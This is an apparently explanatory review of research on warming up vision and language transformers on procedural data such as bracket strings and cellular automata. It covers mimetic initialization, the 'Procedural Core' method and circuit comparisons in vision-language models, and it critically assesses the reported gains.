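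The choice of 64 bracket pairs comes from *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, in which Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained language models on bracket strings before text.

If we hide the third and fourth symbols of the string ( [ ] ) { }, we can restore them with a stack, a list where we add and remove items only at the end. We add each opening bracket to the stack, and each closing bracket removes the last item, which must be of the same kind.

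| Position | Input | Stack afterwards | Depth afterwards | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | ( | 1 | |
| 2 | [ | ( [ | 2 | |
| 3 | hidden | ( | 1 | ] |
| 4 | hidden | empty | 0 | ) |
| 5 | { | { | 1 | |
| 6 | } | empty | 0 | |

A network that always closed the nearest opening bracket to the left would wrongly answer ] for both gaps. Because the program hides only closing brackets, each gap has exactly one correct answer.

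A transformer has no stack, but counting gives the same answers as a stack would. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The gap at position 4 lowers the depth from 1 to 0, so its partner is the latest earlier symbol that raised the depth from 0 to 1, the round bracket at the start. Hu and colleagues use such counts to define the language formally.

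Many matching brackets are far apart. With an opening probability of 0.6, the nesting depth grows by about 0.2 per token. If the program closes every bracket by the end, a string of 196 tokens reaches a depth of about 33 and then ends with about 33 closing brackets in a row. About half of these match opening brackets more than 100 tokens earlier.

Shinnick and colleagues infer from the task that the warm-up teaches the network to track nesting and connect distant tokens. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured how the warm-up affects accuracy on images and did not identify the algorithm the network learned.

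### Gains on photographs

The researchers used ViT-Base for ImageNet and the much smaller ViT-Tiny for five other datasets, and trained each network for 300 passes through the photographs. The table gives test accuracy in percent. For comparison, it includes networks whose initial attention weights were set by a formula, and networks warmed up on the same number of computer-drawn fractals.

| Dataset | Random start | Formula for attention | Fractal warm-up | Bracket warm-up |
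|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.49 | 78.68 | 78.06 | 79.21 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.42 | 57.20 | 55.17 | 58.20 |
| Food-101 | 74.52 | 79.21 | 74.25 | 79.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.29 | 92.89 | 88.98 | 92.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.52 | 70.72 | 64.61 | 71.98 |
| STL-10 | 60.52 | 65.37 | 58.62 | 66.48 |

Pretraining on brackets improved accuracy on all six datasets, by 3.4 points on average. The formula improved accuracy by 2.7 points without any pretraining. Shinnick and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three random seeds for Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100. On those two datasets, the gain over a random start is clear, but the lead of about one point over the formula is less certain.

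Part of the gain remains after further training. After fine-tuning on the smaller datasets, the warmed-up ImageNet model was ahead by 1.66 points on CIFAR-100, 1.34 on Tiny ImageNet and 1.15 on Food-101. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, where every model scored above 98%, the lead was only about 0.1 points. Warming up on fractals gave the largest gain on Tiny ImageNet, 1.83 points.

The warm-up adds 1% to the number of training examples. It uses 15,000 steps of 256 strings, or 3.84 million strings, while 300 passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs make about 385 million image examples. With the warm-up, the network needed about 108 million fewer image examples (28%) to match the ordinary model's accuracy, so each bracket string replaced about 28 image examples.

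Using 108 million fewer examples is equivalent to skipping 84 of the 300 passes through ImageNet, which repeat the same photographs. This reduces the amount of training, but doesn't show that developers could collect 28% fewer photographs.

The 1% figure also applies only to ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so 300 passes give 15 million examples, and the same warm-up adds about 25%. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, so the warm-up has about two and a half times as many examples as the image training. On these two datasets, a randomly initialized network gets considerably less training in total than one given the warm-up.

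### Brackets compared with synthetic images

Researchers had already pretrained vision models without photographs, but still on images. *Pre-training without Natural Images* (Kataoka, Okayasu et al., 2021) introduced FractalDB, a collection of labelled fractal images. To draw a fractal, a program starts from one point, then repeatedly picks a transformation at random from a small set and applies it. Each transformation shifts, turns or stretches the plane, and the points visited form the picture. Each set of transformations defines one class, so nobody has to label the pictures by hand. The network learns to recognise which set produced each picture.

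Pretraining on generated images works well when it is long. *Replacing Labeled Real-image Datasets with Auto-generated Contours* (Kataoka, Hayamizu et al., 2022) pretrained ViT-Tiny on a million fractals and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, reaching 81.6% accuracy, compared with 57.7% when training started from random weights. The pretrained networks attended mainly to the fractals' outlines, so the paper also tested images made only of nested, irregular polygons. These also reached 81.6%, which suggests that contours matter more than fractal structure.

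Synthetic images can also do harm. Polygons with 303 to 402 corners brought CIFAR-100 accuracy down to 33.9%, far below a random start.

Nakamura, Kataoka and colleagues (2023) found in *Pre-training Vision Transformers with Very Limited Synthesized Images* that one fractal per class is enough if the program varies it during training. The table shows their comparison for ViT-Base, fine-tuned on ImageNet. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection of labelled photographs.

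| Pretraining data | Different images | Examples processed | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 2.5 billion | 81.8% |
| Polygons | 21 million | 2.5 billion | 82.4% |
| Projected 3D fractals | 21 million | 2.5 billion | 82.7% |
| Projected 3D fractals, one per class | 21,000 | 307 million | 82.7% |

Each of these runs processed at least 80 times as many examples as the bracket warm-up. The gain was also larger, at 2.9 points compared with 1.7. The training recipes differ enough to matter. The ViT-Base that Nakamura and colleagues trained from a random start scored 79.8%, higher than the 79.21% of the ViT-Base that started from brackets.

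Shinnick and colleagues also tested a warm-up on fractals, using only 3.84 million examples, the same number as for brackets. They reset the patch layer afterward, as they had to do after brackets. This puts fractals at a disadvantage because it discards what the patch layer learned about processing pixels. Keeping the patch layer raised accuracy after the fractal warm-up from 64.61% to 67.35% on CIFAR-100 and from 58.62% to 65.62% on STL-10, but fractals still did worse than brackets on all five small datasets. Brackets therefore work better with this number of examples, at least with these training settings. With hundreds of millions of examples, synthetic images bring much larger gains on small datasets than the bracket warm-up has shown.

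Networks can also use what they learn from synthetic images without training on photographs. In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, Rodriguez-Munoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) trained models only on procedural images, then classified photographs by comparing them with a stored set of reference images. On a test of visual similarity, their model came within 1% of one trained on photographs of places. A network trained only on brackets can't classify photographs this way because it has no trained patch layer.

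A network can learn about images directly from fractals and polygons because they have edges, shapes and textures. Bracket sequences have none of these, so even a small gain from pretraining on them is more relevant to whether different kinds of data require the same computations.

### What the strings must contain

Shinnick and colleagues varied the warm-up to find out what produces the gain. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-100, where the full version adds 3.46 points. When *Procedural Core* (Shinnick, Internò and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same warm-up, accuracy was 73.9% instead of 71.98%, so differences of less than a point between variants mean little.

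Scrambling the order of the tokens in each string reduced accuracy to 67.22%, below the 68.52% of a random start. A scrambled string still contains some information about the hidden brackets. If it has one (, one [ and one ], a hidden bracket must be ), because every opening bracket has a partner. But position no longer helps to tell which bracket belongs in which gap. The gain therefore depends on the order of the brackets, not on how often each occurs or on pretraining alone.

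The number of bracket types also matters:

| Bracket pairs | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 69.05% |
| 32 | 69.78% |
| 64 | 71.98% |
| 80 | 71.83% |

Shinnick and colleagues attribute the benefit to hierarchical structure. But nesting alone can't explain the result, because pretraining on strings with 16 types of bracket gave a gain of only about half a point, even though those strings nest just as deeply as strings with 64. With more types, it is harder to guess a bracket without finding its partner, so the useful part of the task may be retrieving one particular token from far away. The experiments don't separate these two explanations.

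Accuracy peaked at an intermediate length of warm-up. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, where too much training on brackets made later learning from text worse. A network that trains on brackets for too long probably becomes specialised in them.

### Where the benefit is in the weights

Shinnick and colleagues also ran the weight-shuffling control between the warm-up and the image training. In other runs, they kept the warmed-up weights in only four of the twelve layers and gave the other layers random weights.

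| Start of the image training | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| All warmed-up weights | 71.98% | 100% |
| Attention weights shuffled | 70.57% | 59% |
| MLP weights shuffled | 70.71% | 63% |
| All weights shuffled | 69.51% | 29% |
| Only the last four layers kept | 71.66% | 91% |
| Only the middle four layers kept | 70.19% | 48% |
| Only the first four layers kept | 68.91% | 11% |
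| Random start | 68.52% | 0% |

They conclude that the benefit depends on the precise arrangement of the weights. This is mostly right, but 29% of the gain remained after all weights were shuffled, so part of the gain may come just from the sizes of the weights. Evidence from language models is mixed. *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022) recovered over 70% of the benefit of synthetic pretraining on two tasks by copying only the weights' means and standard deviations. However, in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), pretraining did better than an initialization that copied simple weight statistics.

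Attention and MLP layers contribute about equally. Compared with shuffling everything, keeping the arrangement of the attention weights adds 1.2 points, keeping that of the MLP weights adds 1.1, and keeping both adds 2.5. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, so there is little sign that one contribution depends on the other.

The last four layers alone give nearly the whole gain. Ordinary pretraining on images helps mostly through the early layers, and Shinnick and colleagues take this difference as a sign that pretraining on brackets teaches the model something different. We would expect this result if early layers mainly adapt to pixels, since the model can't learn about pixels from brackets. But the middle layers alone give about half of the gain, so the benefit isn't confined to the end of the network.

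### Other languages and the grammar classes

Shinnick and colleagues tried two other artificial languages. In shuffled Dyck, every bracket still has a partner, but pairs may cross, as in ( [ ) ]. Unlike the scrambled strings above, this language has its own rules. The copy language repeats a random sequence, as in a b c a b c, and the network has to restore hidden tokens in the second half.

| Warm-up language | Class according to the warm-up paper | Correct class | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
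|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Regular | Context-sensitive | 66.44% |
| Dyck | Context-free | Context-free | 71.98% |
| Shuffled Dyck | Context-sensitive | Context-sensitive | 70.11% |
| None | – | – | 68.52% |

The classes belong to the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the machine needed to recognise them. A machine with a fixed number of states can recognise a regular language. A context-free language may also require a stack, and a context-sensitive language may require a still more powerful machine.

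The copy language isn't regular if its strings can have any length. To check the second half, a machine has to store the whole first half. With 128 symbols, there are 128ⁿ possible first halves of length n, which exceeds any fixed number of states when n is large enough. A stack doesn't help, because it returns the symbols in reverse order. Hu and colleagues therefore classify the copy language as context-sensitive.

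Any finite set of strings is regular, so all three languages are regular when restricted to strings of one fixed length, and the label can't be used to rank them.

Copying and crossing brackets belong to the same class, yet one reduced accuracy by 2.1 points and the other raised it by 1.6. This undermines the paper's explanation that repetition is too simple to help, crossing brackets are too tangled, and nested brackets lie in between.

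Hu and colleagues suggest a different criterion for language models: a useful language should have hierarchical structure, and transformers should be able to learn it in a way that extends to longer strings. By this criterion, shuffled Dyck should do better than Dyck with many bracket types, since a network can handle crossing brackets by keeping a separate count for each type. It did in their language models, but Dyck with many bracket types did better in the vision experiment.

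The training task may be one reason, because it is ambiguous for shuffled strings but not for Dyck strings. In the shuffled string ( [ _ < _ >, the hidden brackets could be ] and ) in either order, but training counts only one order as correct. With one dataset and three languages, the safest conclusion is that copying didn't help in either setting and that both kinds of bracket string did.

### A formula that does as well

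The formula in the results table challenges the idea of shared computation more strongly. In *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, Trockman and Kolter (2023) found a simple pattern in the attention weights of vision transformers trained on ImageNet. They then set the initial weights of new networks to imitate this pattern, which requires no training.

Attention compares two positions with vectors x and y by computing xᵀW_Q W_Kᵀy, where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. It then takes a weighted mixture of the positions that score highest and passes this through the value matrix W_V and the projection matrix W_P. The formula sets

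W_Q W_Kᵀ ≈ 0.7 Z + 0.7 I, and W_V W_P ≈ 0.4 Z′ − 0.4 I,

where I is the identity matrix and Z and Z′ are random noise. Without the noise, the comparison is proportional to the inner product of x and y, so each patch attends most to patches with similar vectors. Neighbouring patches have similar position markers, which makes attention partly local from the start. The negative sign in the other product means that the layer subtracts some of this local mixture from each patch.

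The formula seems to capture most of what attention weights can contribute as a starting point. Trockman and Kolter's network reached 91.15% on CIFAR-10 when they copied the attention weights and position markers from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and 91.38% when they used the formula instead.

In the original comparison on ImageNet, brackets beat the formula by half a point. *Procedural Core* repeated this comparison with three random seeds:

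| Start | ImageNet accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.6% | 0.2 |
| Formula for attention | 79.5% | 0.7 |
| Bracket warm-up | 79.4% | 0.3 |

Pretraining on brackets still helped, but it no longer beat the formula. Accuracy after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 was also similar for the two, at 89.4% for brackets and 89.1% for the formula, compared with 88.4% for a random start.

A network can therefore get the whole ImageNet gain without learning to match brackets. The formula contains no procedure for tracking nesting or retrieving a particular token. It does draw on images, because it reproduces a pattern that its designers found in trained vision models. They saw a less clear pattern in language models, often with the signs reversed, so it isn't clear that the formula describes something vision and language share.

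The formula and the brackets give equal accuracy, but they may help for different reasons. One test would be to apply the formula and then train on brackets. If the gains added up, the two would be helping in different ways.

If the formula misses something, it is most likely in the MLP layers. In *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs*, Trockman and Kolter (2026) looked for a similar shortcut for these layers and found that giving the first MLP matrix a small nonzero mean speeds up early training. Most of this advantage faded, leaving about half a point on ImageNet after 100 passes. The arrangement of the MLP weights after the bracket warm-up added about one point on CIFAR-100, so the warm-up may give these layers something that no simple formula yet reproduces.

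Shinnick and colleagues argue that the warm-up gives the network more than an early advantage, because the advantage lasts until the end of training. But the formula's advantage also lasts, so a lasting gain doesn't require learned computations.

Stronger training recipes reduce these gains. When Trockman and Kolter used one, the attention formula's improvement on ImageNet shrank from as much as 4.1 points to about 0.5. *Procedural Core*, which compresses the warm-up into a small reusable set of weights, gained 2.2 points with the standard recipe and nothing with a stronger one (82.4% compared with 82.5% for a random start), although it still helped the model locate objects. Nobody tuned the stronger recipes for these starts, so tuning may recover some of the benefit. In language models, too, the gain from synthetic data depends on how the baseline's weights are initialized, according to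 *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026).

The experiments with scrambled strings and shuffled weights are good evidence that the warm-up teaches the network something structured, and that this helps it learn from images. They don't show whether the finished image classifier still uses what the network learned from brackets, because the researchers shuffled the weights before the image training, not after. A direct test would identify the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) that match brackets after the warm-up, and disable them once the network has learned to classify photographs. Hu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on language models and found that the heads acquired from brackets remained important for judging grammar.

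## Procedural data for language models, and one small core for many models

A warm-up on brackets improves vision transformers, although a handcrafted formula for the starting weights does as well. If models learn computations from brackets that suit any kind of data, the warm-up should also help language models. Researchers have tested this more thoroughly on text than on images, using many kinds of procedural data and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

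### Brackets before text

Hu and colleagues trained language models on artificial strings as a warm-up before training them on web text. For a model with 160 million parameters, the best warm-up was 500 steps (about 30 million tokens) of crossing brackets. Nested brackets came second and needed twice as many steps. Both did better than the same kind of warm-up on ordinary text, while random strings did worse than no warm-up. The researchers also tested strings with the same short-range statistics as the crossing brackets, such as how often one symbol follows another, but without the bracket-matching rule. These did worse than real brackets.

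At one billion parameters, the model warmed up on brackets needed 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, to reach the loss that an ordinary model reached after 1.63 billion. That is 33% fewer tokens, and each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the finished model still used what it had learned from brackets. After the warm-up, they looked for the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They trained the whole model on text and then switched off the other half, replacing each head's output with its average. With only the bracket heads on, the model predicted text and judged grammar better than with only the other half or a random half. It still did worse than the full model, so the other heads matter too.

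This is good evidence that the same heads stay important, but weaker evidence that they still do the same thing, because training on text can change what a head computes while the head remains important. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* reports that models became worse at predicting brackets as soon as training on text began, which is a reason for caution. Mixing some brackets into every batch prevented this decline but did not clearly improve the models' predictions of text.

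### Recalling a buried fact

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of algorithms. In some tasks, the model has to transform a list, for example by sorting it or removing repeated items. In the stack task, the model reads a series of instructions to add or remove items and has to list what remains. Another task uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule.

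They first trained very small transformers, with two layers and 16-dimensional vectors, on one of these tasks as a warm-up and then on a test skill. One test skill was recall, in which the model reads 30 pairs of symbols, such as a 7, b 2, c 9, then sees the first symbol of one pair again, say b, and has to answer 2. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy was about 10% without a warm-up and 98% after a warm-up on nested brackets. The transfer makes sense because closing a bracket also requires finding one particular earlier symbol. The recall test uses arbitrary symbols in a short list, so the result concerns a basic operation and provides little evidence about reading long documents.

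Other skills benefited from other kinds of procedural data. Data from the cellular automaton helped most with adding numbers written backwards, raising accuracy from 76% to 91%. Shuffling the procedural sequences removed the gains, and shuffling the trained weights within each layer made accuracy drop sharply. Training the model directly to concentrate its attention on fewer tokens did not reproduce the gains.

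### The same loss with less text

Jiang and colleagues also warmed up models about the size of GPT-2 and measured how much ordinary data the models then needed to match one without a warm-up.

| Ordinary data | Full amount | Procedural tokens | Share of the full amount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 655 million tokens | 2.1 million | 55% |
| CodeParrot (code with comments) | 1 billion tokens | 2.1 million | 67% |
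| DeepMind-Math (worked problems) | 1.6 billion tokens | 10.4 million | 86% |

It is remarkable that 2.1 million tokens of sorted or merged lists can replace 45% of the web text, but part of this effect may come from the baseline. The web-text runs began at the full learning rate, without the usual gradual increase, which could disrupt training more when the weights are random than when they have already had some training. Still, the gains continued in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and 10.5 billion tokens of data.

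*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* reports gains in models with up to 3 billion parameters. Its data come from a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. The rule that updates the cells is a small neural network with random weights. The rule stays the same within a sequence but differs between sequences, so the model has to infer it from the earlier grids. After a warm-up on 164 million tokens of this data, the larger models had 4–6% lower perplexity on text, code and mathematics. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) This warm-up helped more than one on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

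### Which layers carry the gain

To find out which weights from the warm-up helped, Jiang and colleagues kept only the attention weights or only the MLP weights and gave the other layers random values. For ordinary text, the MLP weights were more useful. Keeping only these reduced the amount of web text needed from 55% to 42%, so keeping the attention weights as well had made the warm-up less effective. The attention weights were more useful for Java code without comments, while commented code and worked mathematics problems, which mix language with formal structure, benefited most from keeping both sets of weights.

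The cellular-automata experiments gave the opposite result for text. Resetting the attention weights hurt performance most on both web text and code, and keeping the MLP weights made the model worse on web text. The part of procedural training that helps with language is therefore not always in the same place in the model, perhaps because the two studies used different procedural data.

Training on automata also produced a recognisable mechanism in the attention layers. Some heads in language models look for an earlier occurrence of the current token, which is the first step in continuing a repeated pattern. When researchers counted these heads before any training on text, networks trained on automata had 22 times as many as random networks.

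Researchers can also combine parts of models trained on different tasks. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) had already found that each kind of procedural data improves different skills, and that pretraining on it can work better than pretraining on web text for multiplication. Jiang and colleagues built a network with attention layers from a model trained to remove repeated items and MLP layers from one trained on a cellular automaton. They then trained the combined network on each skill. The table gives accuracy in percent.

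| Starting weights | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Attention from removing repeats | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| MLPs from the automaton | 8.7 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 77.1 |
| Both | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

For reversed addition, each part alone did worse than random weights, but the two together did better. The benefits are therefore not additive in this case, although Jiang and colleagues describe them that way. The parts can be separated, but the effect of one depends on the other.

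### Whether a better baseline removes the gain

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* is the most serious challenge to these results. It repeated one of the cellular-automata experiments with a model of 400 million parameters, and the warm-up lowered perplexity by 5.4%, compared with 8.6% for the original study's best model of that size. It then changed only the spread of the initial random values in the token lookup table, from 1 to 0.02. This improved the model without a warm-up by 9.0% and made it indistinguishable from the model with one.

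With the best starting weights for each method, warming up on brackets and automata still helped when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not when it had a billion. When the warm-up and text shared a fixed computing budget, the warm-up never produced a lower loss than training on text alone, even when training on text alone meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. The largest test used a model with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens. The paper also describes a replication, *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), that reproduced the gain from brackets under the original conditions but not consistently across model sizes, tokenizers and languages.

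Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained models on crossing brackets before ordinary text and tested them on ten benchmarks of reading, science and common sense. The brackets raised the average score of models with 3 billion parameters by 1.3 points, while the same number of extra steps on ordinary text raised it by 0.2. One 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while its counterpart without brackets scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The gain was 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters.

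One study looks mainly at loss and the other at benchmark scores. But Yamaguchi and colleagues set the starting weights in only one way, and most of their comparisons rest on one run each. Nobody has checked whether their gains would remain after the kind of change that removed the gap in the automata experiment. The case for using procedural data to lower loss on a large amount of text is now weak.

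### Retrieval rather than grammar

Loss on text may also be a poor measure of what procedural data contributes. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, warmed up small language models on the stack task, trained them on text and fine-tuned them to answer questions that require several steps. The warm-up left the loss on text about the same or slightly worse, but it raised scores by up to 3.9 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions in which each step depends on the previous answer. Scores did not improve consistently on questions that only require comparing two separate facts.

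Changing the task slightly, from a stack to a queue, removed the benefit. Suppose the instructions are to add A, add B, remove one item and add C. A stack removes the newest item and ends with A and C, while a queue removes the oldest and ends with B and C. The inputs are identical, and both versions led to similar loss on text, but models warmed up on the queue answered questions worse than models that started from random weights. This is hard to explain by easier optimisation alone. The stack task helped most before training on text, less in the middle of it, and not at all afterwards.

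Yamaguchi and colleagues ran a larger study to identify what models learn from brackets. Hu and colleagues had credited brackets with preparing models for grammar, but in the larger study they reliably improved grammatical judgements in only one of 12 combinations of model size and training text. The models' ability to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a passage improved in all 12, and reliably in seven. Cellular automata, which have no grammar, raised benchmark scores about as much as brackets. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that useful procedural data train a model to retrieve something from a specific earlier position. This fits the vision result that brackets helped more when there were more types of bracket to tell apart.

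*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers some independent support. When models were first trained on brackets or automata, abilities that depend on earlier context tended to appear sooner in training. Pattern completion was an exception, and a larger sample is needed, according to the paper.

The results for one training task, removing repeated items, don't fit together well. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that training on it lowered benchmark scores by 7.2 points, and they suggest this is because the task never requires finding a specific position. But in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, attention layers trained on the same task raised recall from 11% to 89%, and the task also helped with web text. The amount of training may matter more than the kind. Jiang and colleagues needed only a few million tokens, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues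 used about a billion, enough for a model to specialise in a task that is of no use later.

### Building a large network from a small core

If procedural data can be generated by a few lines of code, what a network learns from them might fit into a small set of weights. *Procedural Core* tests this idea in four steps:

1. Take a small vision transformer with 12 layers and make layers 2 to 11 share one set of weights. The network now has only three distinct layers, with about a million weights in total, and passes its vectors through the middle one ten times.
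2. Train it on nested brackets, as in the original warm-up.
3. To start a deeper network, copy the first and last layers and repeat the middle one as often as necessary. The copies begin identical, but later training can change each of them separately.
4. To start a wider network, fill each larger matrix with copies of the small one, like tiles, and rescale it so that its overall size stays the same.

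Tiling has a simple effect. If W is a matrix from the core, doubling the width puts four copies of W in a square and halves every entry. An input to the wider layer has two halves, x and y, and both halves of the output are

W(x + y) / 2.

At the start of training, the wide matrix responds only to the average of the two halves of its input. If the halves are equal, the wide layer produces the small layer's output twice, and if they are opposite, it outputs zero. Training has to put the rest of the matrix's capacity to use.

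Reusing one layer makes the core more effective. On CIFAR-100, the core improved accuracy by 4.7 points over random weights, while a three-layer network with the same number of weights but no reuse improved it by 1.7 points. Shinnick and colleagues also found that the core's weights spread their effect over more directions than those of a direct warm-up. Removing the weaker directions reduced the core's benefit much more than the direct warm-up's.

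ViT-Base reached 79.8% on ImageNet when it started from the core, 2.2 points more than from random weights. The core led the direct warm-up and the handcrafted formula by at most 0.4 points, less than its results varied between runs. Its main advantage over them is convenience, because developers can train the core once and reuse it for vision transformers of other sizes.

The gain nearly disappeared in a vision model that learned without labels. Shinnick and colleagues trained a smaller vision transformer with DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2, and classified each image by its nearest neighbours. Accuracy was 0.6 points higher with the core after 100 passes through ImageNet, 0.4 after 200 and 0.3 after 300. When they used a trained linear classifier instead, the final scores were 75.42% with the core and 75.36% without it. The shrinking gap suggests that the core mainly helps early in training.

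In a language model with 124 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens, the core lowered perplexity by about 4% on both web text and code, averaged over three runs. However, the researchers trained a new core for this test, on about 131 million bracket tokens. It already had the 12 layers and width of the final model, so they did not need to enlarge it. The result shows that a language model can start well from one repeated layer, but not that a small core can be scaled up for text. The researchers compared the core only with a default random start, so it is unclear how much a better choice of random weights would have achieved.

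### Abnormally large vectors

Shinnick and colleagues also examined how the core changes a finished vision model. In ordinary vision transformers, a few patches, often from areas with little information, develop much longer vectors than the rest. Earlier research found that these long vectors interfere with the representation of local detail. In ViT-Base trained from random weights, patches with vectors over three times the median length received up to 50.4% of the attention in a layer. With the core, the maximum was 17.7%.

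To trace this effect, the researchers shuffled one group of the core's weights at a time before training on images. Shuffling attention's value and output weights, which determine what it adds to each vector, brought the large vectors back and removed most of the gain in accuracy. Shuffling the query and key weights, or the MLP weights, had much less effect. This makes sense because a vector in the residual stream can only become very large if some layer adds something large to it.

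Having fewer large vectors should help most in tasks that depend on what is where in a picture. The table shows four such tests, all with the vision model frozen after training on ImageNet.

| Test | Measure | Random start | Core | Core with value and output weights shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | Overlap with the correct regions | 26.6 | 28.8 | 26.3 |
| ImageNet-S | Precision of the attention map as an outline | 32.3 | 42.9 | – |
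| VOC07 | Objects located correctly, % | 9.9 | 18.4 | 8.5 |
| NYUv2 | Error in estimated depth (lower is better) | 1.104 | 0.998 | – |

The gain on ImageNet-S follows almost directly from the change in attention. That test uses the model's attention map as the outline of the object, so patches that attract attention for no visual reason spoil the outline. With the stronger training recipe that removed the classification gain, the core still raised the share of objects located on VOC07 by 7.7 points, but it made depth estimates slightly worse.

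The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Shuffling the value and output weights destroys everything the core stored there, so the large vectors and the poorer results could be two separate consequences of the shuffling. A more direct test would suppress the large vectors in an ordinary model by other means and check whether the core's advantage disappears. The comparison also omits the handcrafted formula, which sets the value and output weights so that each layer subtracts part of what it collects. If the formula suppressed large vectors equally well, the effect would not require anything learned from brackets. The analysis also covers only vision models, so it does not explain the lower perplexity on text.

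### A common start and a common end

*Procedural Core* shows that one recipe can produce good starting weights for images and for text, but not that the same weights can serve both. The vision core learned to fill in hidden brackets using the symbols on both sides, while the language core learned to predict the next bracket from those before it. The two networks also differ in design and width. Nobody has compared the two cores to see whether they match brackets in the same way.

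Even if a single core worked for both vision and language models, that would be only modest evidence that they share computation. Both kinds of model can start from random weights of a suitable size, and this doesn't show that the finished models work alike. A starting point affects what a network learns easily, but the data and the task determine much of what it learns. After receiving the core, ViT-Base makes 300 passes through ImageNet, during which every weight can change. Two networks can also arrive at similar computations from different starting points.

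A direct test would give the same core to a vision model and a language model, train both fully, and then disable corresponding heads in each. If the heads that match brackets in the core mattered in both models, and still retrieved particular earlier or distant tokens, the models would share an inherited mechanism. The test would also need a control pair of models that start from identical random weights, because identical starting weights alone can give two networks matching parts.

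## Comparing the circuits and features used for text and for images

Researchers can compare components directly inside a vision-language model, because one network answers the same question about a text and about a picture.

### How to find a circuit

Suppose a vision-language model reads the list "book tree book cup cup ball tree", is asked how many trees it contains, and answers 2. The circuit for this task is the smallest set of components that can produce the answer without help from the rest of the network. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues treat each attention head and each MLP neuron (one of the hidden values inside an MLP block) as a component, and count it separately at every position in the prompt. They search for the circuit as follows:

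1. Pair the prompt with a contrasting one that has a different answer, such as a list with three trees, and run the model on both.
2. Estimate how much the answer would change if one component took its activation from the contrasting prompt. The measure is the logit difference, which is the model's output score for "2" minus its score for "3".
3. Rank the components by this effect and keep the top few per cent.
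4. Run the model on new prompts with only these components working normally, while all the others take their activations from a contrasting prompt. If too little of the model's preference for the right answer survives, keep more components and try again.

An exact version of step 2 would need a separate run for every component, so the researchers use a linear approximation:

effect ≈ |(a′ − a) × slope|,

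where a is the component's activation on the original prompt, a′ is its activation on the contrasting one, and the slope is the rate at which the logit difference changes with a. They average the slope over five inputs between the two prompts, because the slope at a single point can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change.

Step 4 measures faithfulness. With LD for the logit difference,

faithfulness = (LD of circuit − LD with everything replaced) / (LD of full model − LD with everything replaced).

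If the full model gives a difference of 6, the model with every component replaced gives −4, and the circuit gives 4.5, faithfulness is (4.5 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 8.5/10 = 0.85. Nikankin and colleagues choose the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 0.8.

### Five tasks as text and as pictures

Each of the five tasks presents its data in two formats, as text or as an image. A prompt consists of the data, a question in words, and a final position where the answer appears. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with text and then with images.

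| Task | Data as text | Data as image | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | List of objects | Generated picture of the objects | 79 / 71 | 49 / 66 | 89 / 73 |
| Arithmetic | A typed calculation | The same calculation printed in a picture | 99 / 68 | 26 / 23 | 99 / 88 |
| Order of colours | Description of four objects in a row | Computer-drawn scene | 87 / 74 | 77 / 81 | 76 / 46 |
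| Factual recall | Name of a person or landmark | Photograph | 74 / 68 | 83 / 45 | 81 / 67 |
| Sentiment | Description of a scene | Generated picture of the scene | 97 / 93 | 98 / 70 | 99 / 93 |

All three models learned from images and text, and receive images through a separate vision encoder. Gemma-3's language part was trained on images and text from the start, while Qwen2-VL's began with the weights of a text-only model. Accuracy was higher with text in 13 of the 15 comparisons, a gap that Nikankin and colleagues wanted to explain.

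### Overlap and interchange

To compare two circuits, the researchers divide the number of components they share by the number that appear in either one. Large circuits overlap by chance, so the researchers subtract the overlap of random circuits of the same sizes and rescale the result so that identical circuits still score 1. If two circuits of 100 components share 40, the raw overlap is 40/160 = 0.25. If the random overlap is 0.05, the corrected overlap is 0.20/0.95 = 0.21.

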